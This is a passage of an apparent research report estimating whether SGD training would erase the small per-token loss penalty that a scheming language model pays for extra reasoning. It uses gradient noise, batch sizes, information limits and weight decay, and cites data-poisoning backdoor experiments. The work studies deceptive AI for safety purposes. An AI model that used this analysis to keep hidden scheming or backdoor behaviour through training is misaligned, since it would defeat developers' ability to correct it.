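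Extra width can also be wasted. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) notes that the excess parameters in an oversized model learn the same features as the others and, in the extreme, add nothing. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which language models still worked with layers deleted or reordered.

In all the fitted laws, however, larger models still do better, so giving up capacity raises loss on average. Inbar and Sernau go further, proposing that above a certain scale, loss depends on how many parameters a model has and hardly at all on where in the model they are. They tested this only on models with three to eight layers, so their results are weak evidence about a network with a hundred layers.

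A scaling law gives the average value of capacity that developers add throughout a network, whereas SGD would tend to put the scheming where it raises the loss least. For a given f, the reference penalty is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. The formula predicts that the penalty rises in a straight line from the origin as f increases. If spare capacity absorbs the reasoning, the penalty would instead stay near zero until that capacity ran out, and only then start to climb.

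### Reasoning on only some tokens

If a schemer reasons about its situation on only a fraction q of tokens, and doing so raises the loss by δ on each of them, the average penalty over all tokens is qδ. If q is one in a thousand, the average is 3×10⁻⁸ nats per token, although the penalty is still 3×10⁻⁵ nats on each token where the schemer does this reasoning.

Carlsmith's 0.1% could also be an average over all tokens. If the schemer does all of this reasoning on 1% of the tokens, it uses 10% of its capacity on each of them. By the formula, the penalty on those tokens is about 3×10⁻³ nats, while the average over all tokens stays near the reference value. The penalty on a given token therefore depends on whether a quoted value of f means a share of each token's computation or a share of the total.

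The loss penalty also depends on whether those tokens are easy or hard to predict. A passage that prompts a schemer to consider its chances might be hard to predict, and that is where the model can least spare the capacity. Either way, an average over all text would hide the pattern, while a token-by-token comparison would show most differences near zero and a few much larger.

### Measuring the penalty directly

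None of these scaling studies compares a schemer with an otherwise identical honest model. Schwethelm and colleagues come closest by comparing models with matched computation, but their fitted law typically differs from the measured losses by about 0.01 nats, over 300 times the reference penalty.

To measure the loss penalty from scheming in a real network, an experimenter would have to copy the trained model, remove the scheming from one copy, train both further on the same text in the same order, and compare their losses on the same test tokens. The further training would give the freed layers time to learn something else. Without it, the loss might not change, even though those layers could have learned something useful. In the toy with one weight, setting w to 0 was enough to measure all of δ. The experiment requires a model known to be scheming, exact knowledge of which computation is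 the scheming, and a way to remove it without damaging anything else.

A planted side task would be easier. One group of models would have to work out some irrelevant quantity while predicting text, and a control group would receive the answer as an input and only have to copy it. The experimenter could vary how much of the network the task occupies. For a model with a billion parameters, the 2022 constants predict a penalty of 0.013 nats when the task takes 10% of capacity and 0.0012 nats when it takes 1%. If the spread between seeds is 2.67×10⁻³ nats, as in the OpenEuroLLM runs, a single pair of runs should be enough to detect the 10% penalty at two standard errors, while the 1% penalty should take about 40 runs of each kind. A task that takes 0.1% would need about 3,900 runs of each kind, so the experimenter would have to extrapolate from larger tasks. That extrapolation would not account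 for any spare capacity that absorbs the smallest tasks.

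## Measuring gradient noise and the critical batch size

The usual measure of gradient noise is the gradient noise scale, which developers use to choose batch sizes. Because it is a single figure for the whole network, the gradient from a penalty of 3×10⁻⁵ nats could be much easier or much harder to detect than the noise scale suggests.

### The best step on a noisy gradient

McCandlish and colleagues derive the noise scale by working out how far SGD should move when it has only an estimate of the gradient. Let G be the gradient over all the data and g the estimate from a minibatch of B examples. The gradients of single examples vary around G with covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each gradient entry, and the other cells hold the covariances between pairs of entries. Because g is an average over B independent examples, its covariance is Σ/B.

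The result of a step also depends on how the loss surface curves. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes the curvature. For a small step with learning rate η,

L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η·Gᵀg + ½η²·gᵀHg

Averaging over all the minibatches that SGD might have drawn gives

E[L(θ − ηg)] ≈ L(θ) − η|G|² + ½η²·(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

The noise cancels in the middle term because g equals G on average, but it remains in the last term because squared errors do not cancel. Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so tr(HΣ) adds up the noise with more weight on directions where the loss curves sharply.

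Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives the best learning rate:

η_best = η_max / (1 + B_noise/B), where η_max = |G|²/(GᵀHG) and B_noise = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG)

B_noise is the gradient noise scale. Substituting η_best into the average loss shows that the improvement from one step is divided by the same factor, 1 + B_noise/B. If the noise scale is 500,000 tokens, a batch of 50,000 tokens achieves 9% of the improvement that an exact gradient would give, a batch of 500,000 achieves half, and a batch of 5 million achieves 91%.

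The Hessian of a large network is expensive to compute. If the loss curved equally in every direction, H would cancel and leave the simplified noise scale:

B_simple = tr(Σ)/|G|²

McCandlish and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic, but they find that the two versions usually differ only by a small constant factor.

Adding up many steps gives a trade-off over a whole run. Let S be the number of steps and E the number of examples needed to reach a given loss, and let S_min and E_min be the smallest possible values of each. Then

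(S/S_min − 1)·(E/E_min − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is the minimum data divided by the minimum number of steps, E_min/S_min, and the theory predicts that it roughly equals the noise scale. A run at the critical size needs twice the minimum of both steps and data. A batch ten times the critical size needs only 1.1 times the minimum number of steps but 11 times the minimum data, according to a table in *Scaling Law for Language Models Training Considering Batch Size* (Shuai, Wang and colleagues, 2024). If the data are fixed, the run has too few steps. At 32 million tokens per batch, 100 billion tokens allow only about 3,000 steps.

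### Two gradient norms are enough

Nobody needs to compute Σ to estimate the simplified noise scale. The squared length of a minibatch gradient is, on average,

E|g|² = |G|² + tr(Σ)/B

The measured length of the gradient overstates the true length, and the excess shrinks as the batch grows. Measuring the length at two batch sizes gives two equations, which can be solved for the true length and the noise level. Large runs already produce both measurements, because each processor computes a gradient on its own share of the batch before the processors average their results.

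Suppose eight processors handle 100,000 tokens each. The squared length averages 0.24 before they combine their gradients and 0.065 afterwards. (These numbers are invented.) Then

|G|² = (800,000 × 0.065 − 100,000 × 0.24) / 700,000 = 0.04

tr(Σ) = (0.24 − 0.065) / (1/100,000 − 1/800,000) = 20,000

and the noise scale is 20,000/0.04 = 500,000 tokens.

The estimate of |G|² is sensitive to noise because it comes from subtracting two similar numbers. If the second measurement had happened to be 0.03, the estimate would have been zero. McCandlish and colleagues therefore smooth the two estimates separately over many steps before dividing one by the other.

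The noise scale also depends on the learning rate. When McCandlish and colleagues cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16, the noise scale rose by a factor of 16, and it fell back once they restored the ratio. With smaller steps, the weights settle closer to the bottom of the loss surface, where the true gradient is smaller but the noise is about the same. The noise scale measured in a badly tuned run is therefore a poor estimate of its value in a well-tuned run.

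### Measured noise scales

McCandlish and colleagues found critical batch sizes ranging from 20 images, for a small network that compresses pictures of house numbers, to an estimated 10 million or more observations, for a system that plays the video game Dota 2 five-a-side. They lacked the resources to measure the largest size directly. The simplified noise scale predicted the critical size to within roughly a factor of ten. For image classification on ImageNet, the noise scale was 30,000 images and the critical size was 15,000, while for one-on-one Dota they were 300,000 and 3 million frames. For a small pre-transformer language model, the critical size rose from 700 tokens early in training to an average of about 100,000.

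*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers modern networks much better. It recorded the noise scale throughout 433 training runs, and 178 of these runs trained transformer language models with 22 million to a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of web text. The noise scale reached about a million tokens in these language models. It was roughly the same for every model size at equal loss, and larger models ended with higher values mainly because their losses were lower. Well-tuned runs also followed nearly the same path when their batch sizes differed by a factor of 16.

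Aach and colleagues define the critical batch size more strictly than McCandlish and colleagues, as the point where a run needs 20% more data than a small-batch run to reach the same loss. The noise scale underestimated this batch size for language and image-generation models and overestimated it for image classifiers. They ran most settings with only one seed, and their largest language model is tiny by current standards, so we can only guess whether the results extend to a model trained on trillions of tokens.

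### Branching a run from a checkpoint

In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) present the most serious challenge to the noise scale. They used the 1 and 7 billion parameter versions of OLMo, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. They started several copies from each of many saved checkpoints, gave each copy a different batch size, scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, and trained each copy for another 2 billion tokens. They defined the critical batch size as the largest batch size whose smoothed loss stayed within 0.01 nats of the losses at all smaller sizes.

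The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 16.8 million tokens, in both models. The noise scale, estimated at similar points in training, was several orders of magnitude lower, and in the 7-billion-parameter model it did not follow the same trend.

Merrill and colleagues say they set the tolerance of 0.01 nats "arbitrarily". It is about 330 times the reference penalty. Others use tighter standards that are still much too coarse for our purpose. For example, *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) treats batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens as all below the critical size because their best losses agree within 0.004 nats, which is 130 times the reference penalty.

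The tolerance is also large compared with what a model learns in 2 billion tokens. By our calculation from the scaling law that Shuai and colleagues fitted to their own models, going from 600 to 602 billion tokens lowers the loss by only about 0.0002 nats. Late in training, a copy that learned nothing from those tokens would therefore pass the test. Passing can show that a large batch does no serious harm, but hardly that it uses its data efficiently. Aach and colleagues make a related point when they compare Merrill's measure to a "maximum stable batch size", the largest batch that does not break training. This limitation probably explains much of the disagreement.

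The rest may come from the theory's assumptions. McCandlish and colleagues derived the noise scale for plain SGD, but developers train language models with Adam and similar optimizers, which rescale the gradient. The simplified noise scale also ignores curvature. For example, a model might have two weights whose gradients both have a variance of 100 across examples. If one weight has a curvature of 100 and a true gradient of 0.1, and the other has a curvature of 1 and a true gradient of 1, the simplified noise scale is 200/1.01, or about 200 examples, while the full one is 10,100/2, or about 5,000. Aach and colleagues suspect a similar effect in language models, because a few tokens are very common and most are rare.

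Merrill and colleagues used their measurements to design a batch-size warmup, in which the batch grows during training. They started a 1-billion-parameter model at 1,024 documents per batch, then doubled the batch after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. After a final stage in which the learning rate fell to zero, the loss was 2.5433 nats, compared with 2.5486 for a run that stayed at 1,024 documents and 2.5506 for one that stayed at 4,096. The warmup run took 43% fewer updates than the 1,024-document run.

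The saving in updates is real, but the improvement in loss may be due to chance. If these runs vary between seeds as much as the much smaller OpenEuroLLM model did, the gap of 0.0053 nats is only about 1.4 standard deviations. Also, before the final stage, the run that used the large batch throughout had a lower loss than the small-batch run, even though its batch was supposed to be too large for most of training.

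There are at least two reasons to expect larger batches to help later in a run. McCandlish and colleagues point out that the true gradient shrinks as the loss approaches a minimum. The noise may also grow. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) finds more gradient noise in OLMo models the further their weights are from the starting point. However, this evidence comes from changing the weights at random, which is not how training changes them.

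### Batch sizes in recent large runs

Developers' reports show how much data each training update averages over for current models. The table includes DeepSeek-V4 for comparison. We converted batch sizes from sequences to tokens where necessary and calculated the update counts, except the total for the larger LLM-jp-4 model, which comes from its report.

| Run | Training tokens | Tokens per batch | Updates |
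|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4, larger model | 33 trillion | up to 94.4 million | at least 350,000 |
| Arcee Trinity Large | 17 trillion | raised to 134.2 million | at least 127,000 |
| LLM-jp-4, 8 billion parameters | 10.5 trillion | 2.1 million, then 8.4 million | 3.5 million |
| LLM-jp-4, 32 billion parameters | 10.5 trillion | 4.2 million, then 8.4 million | 2 million |
| Instella-MoE | 7.1 trillion | 16.8 million | 423,000 |
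| Run at the Allen Institute for AI | 2.07 trillion | raised from 1 million to 25.2 million | at least 82,000 |

The figures come from the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) and, for the last row, *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026).

Arcee's largest batch is eight times Merrill's plateau and more than a hundred times the highest noise scales that Aach and colleagues measured in language models. It may still be below the critical size for Arcee's model, Trinity Large. The noise scale rises as the loss falls, and Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters, probably reached a much lower loss than the models in either study.

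Most of these models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. The larger LLM-jp-4 model uses 8 of 128 experts per token, so each expert processes on average only a sixteenth of the batch, or about 520,000 tokens out of 8.4 million. The gradient for a computation inside one expert is therefore noisier than the full batch size suggests.

### The signal-to-noise ratio of one direction

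The noise scale divides all the noise in the network by all the signal. To judge a particular penalty, we need the same ratio along the direction in which the weights would have to move to remove it. Let u be a vector of length one that points in this direction. The true slope along u is uᵀG, and its variance from example to example is uᵀΣu. For a batch of B examples, the signal-to-noise ratio is

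SNR = |uᵀG| / √(uᵀΣu/B) = √(B/B_u), where B_u = uᵀΣu/(uᵀG)²

B_u is the noise scale of that direction. At batch size B = B_u, the slope is as large as the standard deviation of its estimate. If the noise is roughly normal, the estimate then has the wrong sign in about 16% of updates.

*Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters* (2020) squares this ratio for a single weight and a single example, which gives 1/B_u. *Cockpit* (2021), a tool for debugging training runs, averages that quantity over all the weights. The average is useful for choosing a batch size but doesn't show how directions differ.

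For a direction chosen at random, the ratio of expected variance to expected squared slope is the same as for the whole gradient, so the ordinary noise scale is a fair guide to B_u. But the direction that removes a penalty is not random. If its slope is close to zero, B_u can be very large while the network's noise scale hardly changes, because one small slope adds almost nothing to |G|².

*Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (2026) shows how to measure the ratio for one direction without computing a gradient. The experiment shifted the weights of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, slightly forwards and backwards along one fixed direction and compared the losses on classifying text as positive or negative. Repeating this with 200 independent batches at each batch size gave the typical slope and its spread. The slope and spread were equal at a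 batch size of about 128 to 256 examples.

One experiment also gives direct evidence that a few directions can respond very differently from the rest. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, raised the batch size of a language model 16-fold partway through training and multiplied the learning rate by four. The model fell behind a copy that kept the small batch. They then kept the small-batch updates in only the 768 most sharply curved of about 85 million directions, which removed between 35% and 59.5% of the gap over the next 8% of training. Doing the same in 768 random directions changed the gap by at most 3%. A slight penalty could easily lie along a flat direction instead, so the experiment does not measure B_u for such a penalty.

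### What a single batch can detect

To estimate B_u for the reference penalty, imagine a straight path along which the extra computation fades and the average loss falls evenly by δ. The change in loss differs from token to token, and some tokens get worse. Let s be the standard deviation of these changes. If the path has length d and each token's loss also changes evenly along it, the slope is δ/d and the noise per token is s/d. The length cancels:

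B_u = (s/δ)²

A longer path reduces the slope and the noise by the same factor, but it still takes more updates to cover.

The table below uses δ = 3×10⁻⁵ and a batch of 1 million tokens. This batch is twice the noise scale in the eight-processor example, so it is above the critical size if the theory is right. The calculation assumes the values of s, that tokens are independent, and that the noise in a batch is normally distributed.

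| Spread between tokens, s (nats) | Noise scale of the direction, B_u (tokens) | SNR in one batch | Chance that the slope has the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 110,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 11 million | 0.3 | 38% |
| 0.3 | 100 million | 0.1 | 46% |
| 1 | 1.1 billion | 0.03 | 49% |

At s = 0.3, a batch of 1 million tokens estimates the gradient as a whole fairly well but gets the sign of the slope along this direction wrong almost half the time. Even Arcee's batch of 134 million tokens would give a ratio of only 1.2. A batch above the critical size can therefore be too small to resolve this direction in one update, though the slope's effect can still add up over many updates.

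In the top row, however, the direction is easier to detect than the gradient as a whole. A small δ can still be easy to detect if removing the computation changes every token's loss by nearly the same amount, but it is much harder to detect if the changes are large and mostly cancel. Correlation between tokens in the same document would usually make detection harder too, since a million tokens would then provide fewer than a million independent measurements.

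Nobody has measured s for a schemer's extra reasoning, but it could be estimated for a stand-in, the planted side task from the previous section. An experimenter could take a model that computes the irrelevant quantity itself and train two copies further on the same text, giving the answer to only one. The difference between their final weights would roughly give the direction that removes the computation. The experimenter could then shift the original model slightly along that direction, with the answer supplied, and record the change in loss on each token. These changes would give both the slope and its spread.

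## How weak gradients add up over trillions of tokens

When a slope is faint, the gradient estimated from a batch of a million tokens can have the wrong sign almost half the time, but a training run contains many thousands of batches. The slope moves a weight the same way at every update, while the noise moves it in random directions that mostly cancel. The smallest loss difference SGD can act on therefore depends on how long the signal can accumulate and on what interrupts it.

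### Drift and diffusion

Suppose the true slope along some direction has a constant value μ, and a single token estimates it with standard deviation σ. A batch of B independent tokens then has a standard deviation of σ/√B. After T updates of plain SGD at learning rate η, the slope has moved the weights by

drift = η·T·μ

The variances of independent errors add, so the noise has moved the weights by a random amount with standard deviation

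diffusion = η·√T·σ/√B

Dividing one by the other gives the accumulated signal-to-noise ratio:

drift/diffusion = (μ/σ)·√(TB) = (μ/σ)·√n

where n is the number of tokens in the whole run. The learning rate and the batch size cancel, and the ratio grows with the square root of the tokens seen.

In the top row for the toy model with one weight, the slope was 3×10⁻⁵, the noise per update was 0.003 and the learning rate was 0.2. After 100 updates, the slope has moved the weight by 0.0006 and the noise has moved it ten times as far. After 10,000 updates, each has moved it by 0.06. By 350,000 updates, the slope could have moved the weight by 2.1, twice the distance it has to travel, while the noise has moved it by about 0.35.

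*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) proves a version of this result for a network's predictions on new data, assuming bounded noise and small steps. It also proposes changing the Adam optimizer to update a weight only when its squared average gradient is larger than the variance of the batch estimate. This rule is meant to stop networks from memorizing noise, but it could also block a gradient that is weak in every batch but clear over the whole run.

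*Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) describes a "drift phase" early in training, when average gradients are much larger than their fluctuations, and a later "diffusion phase", when the reverse is true. Drift continues in the diffusion phase, and although it is smaller than the noise at each update, it can still determine where a weight ends up.

### The information limit

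The same arithmetic gives the smallest loss difference that the training data could reveal by any method. Imagine running one model with and without the extra computation on the same n tokens. If the difference in loss has an average of δ and a standard deviation of s from token to token, its measured average has a standard error of s/√n. For δ to be z standard errors from zero, it has to be at least

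δ ≈ z·s/√n

SGD can in principle reach this information limit, δ = zs/√n. On the straight path from the previous section, the slope is δ/d and the noise per token is s/d, so the signal-to-noise ratio accumulated over n tokens is δ√n/s, which equals z at this δ. Seed variance does not affect this limit because the two versions of the model differ only in the extra computation.

*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) cites a reported training length of 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3 70B. With s = 0.1 and z = 3, the limit for a run of that length is about 8×10⁻⁸ nats, nearly 400 times smaller than the reference penalty.

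But tokens from the same document are not independent. If each document has m tokens and the loss changes on any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then n tokens are equivalent to only n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. The table shows the limit for 15 trillion tokens at z = 3, with documents of 4,096 tokens. The last column gives the number of independent tokens needed to detect the reference penalty.

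| Spread between tokens, s (nats) | Limit, independent tokens | Limit, ρ = 0.1 | Limit, ρ = 1 | Independent tokens needed for 3×10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.7×10⁻⁹ | 1.6×10⁻⁷ | 5.0×10⁻⁷ | 1 million |
| 0.1 | 7.7×10⁻⁸ | 1.6×10⁻⁶ | 5.0×10⁻⁶ | 100 million |
| 1 | 7.7×10⁻⁷ | 1.6×10⁻⁵ | 5.0×10⁻⁵ | 10 billion |

The reference penalty is below the limit in only one cell, where the spread is one nat and each document counts as a single token. Lack of information is therefore very unlikely to be what stops training for this penalty.

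It is less clear whether SGD can resolve much smaller penalties. If scheming takes 0.0001% of a model's capacity, scaling laws give an estimated penalty of about 3×10⁻⁸ nats, which is below the limit at s = 0.1. But a computation that small would probably also change the loss on each token by less. If s shrinks in proportion to the penalty δ, the number of tokens needed to resolve it stays the same.

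Training on the same text repeatedly does not lower the limit, because the sampling error in a fixed dataset pushes the weights the same way on every pass and adds up like a real signal. Litman and Guo's theorem includes a term for this error, and that term shrinks only as the number of distinct examples grows.

### How far the weights can move

SGD may fail to act on a difference well above the information limit because the weights run out of time to move. As noted earlier, plain SGD needs about d²/(ηδ) updates to cover a path of length d. To finish within T updates, δ has to be at least

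δ ≈ d²/(ηT)

This is the movement limit for plain SGD. If the learning rate changes during the run, the sum of the learning rates replaces ηT.

In the toy model, with d = 1, η = 0.2 and 350,000 updates, the movement limit is 1.4×10⁻⁵ nats, about half the reference penalty. If the path length d were doubled, the limit would rise to 5.7×10⁻⁵ nats, above the penalty, and training could not finish removing the computation, however clear the signal. Nobody knows the value of d for a schemer, which depends on how many weights have to change and by how much.

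Training on ten times as many tokens at the same batch size lowers the information limit by a factor of 3.2 and the movement limit by a factor of ten. If developers instead keep the number of tokens fixed and make each batch ten times larger, the information limit stays the same but the movement limit rises tenfold, unless they also raise the learning rate.

Rounding might add to the problem, since storing weights with few digits can erase very small updates. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) reports that training in 4-bit arithmetic slows the learning of rare facts, which the overall loss curve does not show. This is only indirect evidence about rounding, and developers often keep a more precise copy of the weights to avoid losing small updates.

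### What erases the signal

The square-root growth assumes that SGD keeps everything it has accumulated, but curvature prevents this. Suppose the weight that carries the extra computation is also useful for the task, so that the task loss curves upward, with curvature h, as the weight moves away from its current value. The weight then settles around a point μ/h away, where the upward slope of the task loss balances the push from the penalty, and noise makes it fluctuate around that point.

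A gradient's effect on the weight also fades after about 1/(ηh) updates, so the accumulated signal-to-noise ratio levels off at √(2/(ηh)) times the ratio for one update. In the toy example, a curvature of 0.01 would make this effect fade after 500 updates and limit the final ratio to about 0.3, compared with 5.9 on an even slope. The weight would move only 0.3% of the way toward the lean solution, so most of the extra computation would remain.

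Weight decay also erases old updates, because AdamW shrinks every weight slightly at each step. *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) points out that this makes the weights a moving average of past updates, in which recent ones count most. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, the average covers about the last 1/(ηλ) updates. *Power Lines* (2025) expresses this as a fraction of the run, B/(ηλD), where B is the batch size in tokens and D is the number of training tokens. According to *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025), this timescale largely determines how much the data from each stage of training influence the final model.

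Bordt and colleagues used the same idea to estimate how much large models forget. They calculated that by the end of OLMo-7B's training, updates from the first 40% of the run had decayed to almost nothing. For Llama 3 405B, they had to assume the decay setting, and they calculated that the same was true of the first 10%. When they varied the decay setting in a 124-million-parameter model, forgetting was always faster than this calculation predicts.

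Weight decay gradually erases the effect of old updates, but this does little harm to a signal that is present in every batch, because old noise fades along with the old signal and new batches replace the signal. With a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁴, a weight decay of 0.1 and a run of 350,000 updates, the weights reflect an average over about 50,000 updates. By our calculation, this raises the smallest detectable penalty by a factor of only 1.9.

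Changes in a gradient's direction hinder accumulation more. Removing the same computation may require different weight changes as the rest of the network develops. If the useful direction stays the same for k updates and then becomes unrelated to its previous direction, the pushes from successive periods add up no faster than noise. The ratio of accumulated push to noise then stops growing at √k times its single-update value, however long the run lasts. With a ratio of 0.01 per update and k = 1,000, the limit is about 0.3. None of the works discussed here measures k for a small penalty, and a direction that turns gradually would hinder accumulation less than this example suggests.

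### A computation behind a switch

Even on a path with no barrier, the slope may be very uneven. Suppose a model runs the extra computation with probability p, controlled by an adjustable number θ:

p = sigmoid(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

If running the computation costs δ, the average loss is higher by δp. Its gradient with respect to θ is

δ·p(1 − p)

The gradient is δ/4 at p = 0.5 but only about δ/1,000 at p = 0.999, even though the loss there includes almost the full penalty. The gradient also vanishes near p = 0, but there the penalty is close to zero.

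When the steps are small, we can treat the updates as continuous and calculate how many it takes to get from θ₀ to θ₁:

T = [2(θ₀ − θ₁) + 2 sinh θ₀ − 2 sinh θ₁] / (ηδ)

The table uses the toy's learning rate of 0.2 and the reference penalty, and leaves out noise.

| Starting probability | Gradient at the start | Updates needed to reach p = 0.1 | Probability after 350,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
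| 0.5 | 0.25δ | 2.2 million | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.09δ | 4.4 million | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099δ | 20 million | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 0.001δ | 171 million | 0.999 |

If the slope were constant, the same penalty would remove the computation completely in about 167,000 updates. Plain SGD takes longest to turn the computation off when p is close to 1, as it would be for a schemer that reasons about its situation on nearly every input.

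If the noise comes only from differences in the penalty between tokens, it shrinks by the same factor p(1 − p) as the signal, so the signal-to-noise ratio is the same at every p. In that case, the weights have not had enough time to move, and more information would not help. If θ also depends on weights that serve other purposes, the noise in those weights does not shrink, so the signal also gets harder to detect.

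Training also removes the last traces of the computation very slowly. Once p is small, it falls roughly as 1/(ηδT), so making it ten times smaller takes about ten times as many updates. A computation that runs on very few inputs could therefore persist, but it would add very little to the average loss.

### Learning in order of frequency

A skill that is useful on few tokens contributes little to the average gradient, so experiments on how models learn rare skills provide some evidence about weak signals. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that networks learn separate skills in order of how often each is useful. If those frequencies follow a power law, the loss falls smoothly even though the network learns each skill as a distinct unit.

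Later work mostly supports this order of learning. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) finds that language models learn frequent tokens early and rare ones much later. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that under plain SGD, the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites studies in which models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them, so a skill may come late because it builds on others, not only because it is rare.

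Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, controlled how often a task appeared in the training data. They trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text and inserted two artificial tasks (comparing symbols in a hidden order and modular addition). The frequency of these tasks ranged from about a thousand examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Models learned the more frequent tasks first, and only the larger models learned the rare ones.

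Small models apparently failed because they forgot the task between examples. Huang and colleagues found that the models learned less when the same number of examples came in clumps with longer gaps between them. They also measured whether gradients from ordinary text disturbed the neurons used for the comparison task. In a 20-million-parameter model, the cosine similarity between those gradients and the task's direction was 0.10 ± 0.09, so ordinary text often moved the weights along that direction by accident. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the similarity averaged close to zero and varied by only 0.02.

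They explain this with a simplified linear model that has room for N features. At its optimum, the model keeps the N features with the highest product of frequency and strength. A feature that helps a little on every token therefore has the same priority as one that helps a lot on a few tokens, if the average benefit is the same. By analogy, reasoning that does nothing for the task should be the first to be replaced by something useful. But this ranking describes the optimum of a linear model, and SGD in a large language model may not reach the corresponding optimum.

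### Rare but strong signals

Data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to make a model misbehave, tests whether models learn from rare signals. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. About 250 planted documents were enough to teach models of every size to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack did not work with 100 documents.

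For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Each document contained 400 to 900 tokens of gibberish, or about 160,000 in total at the midpoint of that range. If we assume that learning the trigger lowered the loss by 5 nats on each of those tokens, the average loss over all the training data fell by about 3×10⁻⁶ nats, a tenth of the reference penalty. The true reduction may be much smaller, because after a few gibberish tokens a model can predict more gibberish without having learned the trigger. If the trigger helped on only the first ten gibberish tokens in each document, the average loss fell by 5×10⁻⁸ nats.

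So training can act on something that changes the average loss by less than 3×10⁻⁵ nats. But a rare, strong signal is much easier to detect than a common, tiny one with the same average. Suppose a change to the weights lowers the loss by an average of a on a fraction q of tokens, with a spread of s_q among them, and has no effect elsewhere. The accumulated signal-to-noise ratio is then about

√(qn) · a/√(a² + s_q²)

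Here qn is the number of tokens on which the signal occurs. For a given qn, the total amount of training data doesn't matter, which fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the effect of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data.

If the effect on each affected token averages a = 3 nats, with a spread of s_q = 3 nats, 18 occurrences give a signal-to-noise ratio of 3. When one token in 100,000 is affected, the average effect equals the reference penalty of 3×10⁻⁵ nats per token, and 18 occurrences take 1.8 million tokens. If the same average effect is spread evenly over all tokens with s = 0.1 nats, detecting it takes 100 million tokens. A schemer might instead incur a penalty of 3×10⁻³ nats on only 1% of tokens. If the spread is 0.1 nats on those tokens and zero elsewhere, about 1 million tokens are enough, because the other 99% add no noise.

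The 100 documents, each with hundreds of gibberish tokens, therefore probably failed because the weights moved too little or the model forgot what it had learned, not because the documents contained too little information. Another experiment by Souly and colleagues supports this. They continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on text that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they packed more of the poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data.

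Rare signals also have a disadvantage, since later training can erase their effect. In the same experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Bordt and colleagues added benchmark questions to the training data of a small model up to 144 times each, and found that the effect disappeared after enough further training on new text. Questions spread evenly through the run had the strongest effect on the final model. A penalty that occurs in every batch cannot fade in this way, but its gradient competes with everything else the model is learning from the same tokens.

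### Planting a small cost

We therefore can't infer much from the poisoning experiments about a penalty of 3×10⁻⁵ nats on every token. A direct test would add a small, known penalty for some computation and check whether training removes that computation. The nearest example is a study by Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, which was meant to make models cheaper to run. They added a penalty on active neurons to the loss of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and trained it on about 30 billion tokens. With a coefficient of 2×10⁻⁵, the average number of active neurons per layer fell from 911 to 29 out of 5,632. Most of the drop came within the first billion tokens.

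The coefficient is a multiplier, not a loss in nats, so it cannot be compared directly with the reference penalty, although the two numbers look close. Cetin and colleagues do not report the penalty. Their formula averages over all the neurons in a layer, while their published code seems to sum over them. If an active neuron has an average output of 1, the original model's penalty would be about 3×10⁻⁶ nats by the formula and 0.02 nats by the code. The larger figure is more plausible, because the loss on text rose from 2.255 to 2.297 nats, and training would hardly raise it by 0.042 nats to lower the penalty by a few millionths of a nat. The penalty also lowers every active neuron's output on every token, which makes its gradient unusually consistent.

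The timing of the penalty seems to matter. In another run, Cetin and colleagues trained for 5,000 updates without it, then increased it gradually over the next 5,000. The final coefficient was 15 times higher, but 108 neurons per layer stayed active. This fits the idea that a computation is harder to remove once a network depends on it. With the usual early penalty, over 30% of the neurons became permanently inactive. A neuron of this type has no gradient while it is off, a more extreme case of the switch with p near 0.

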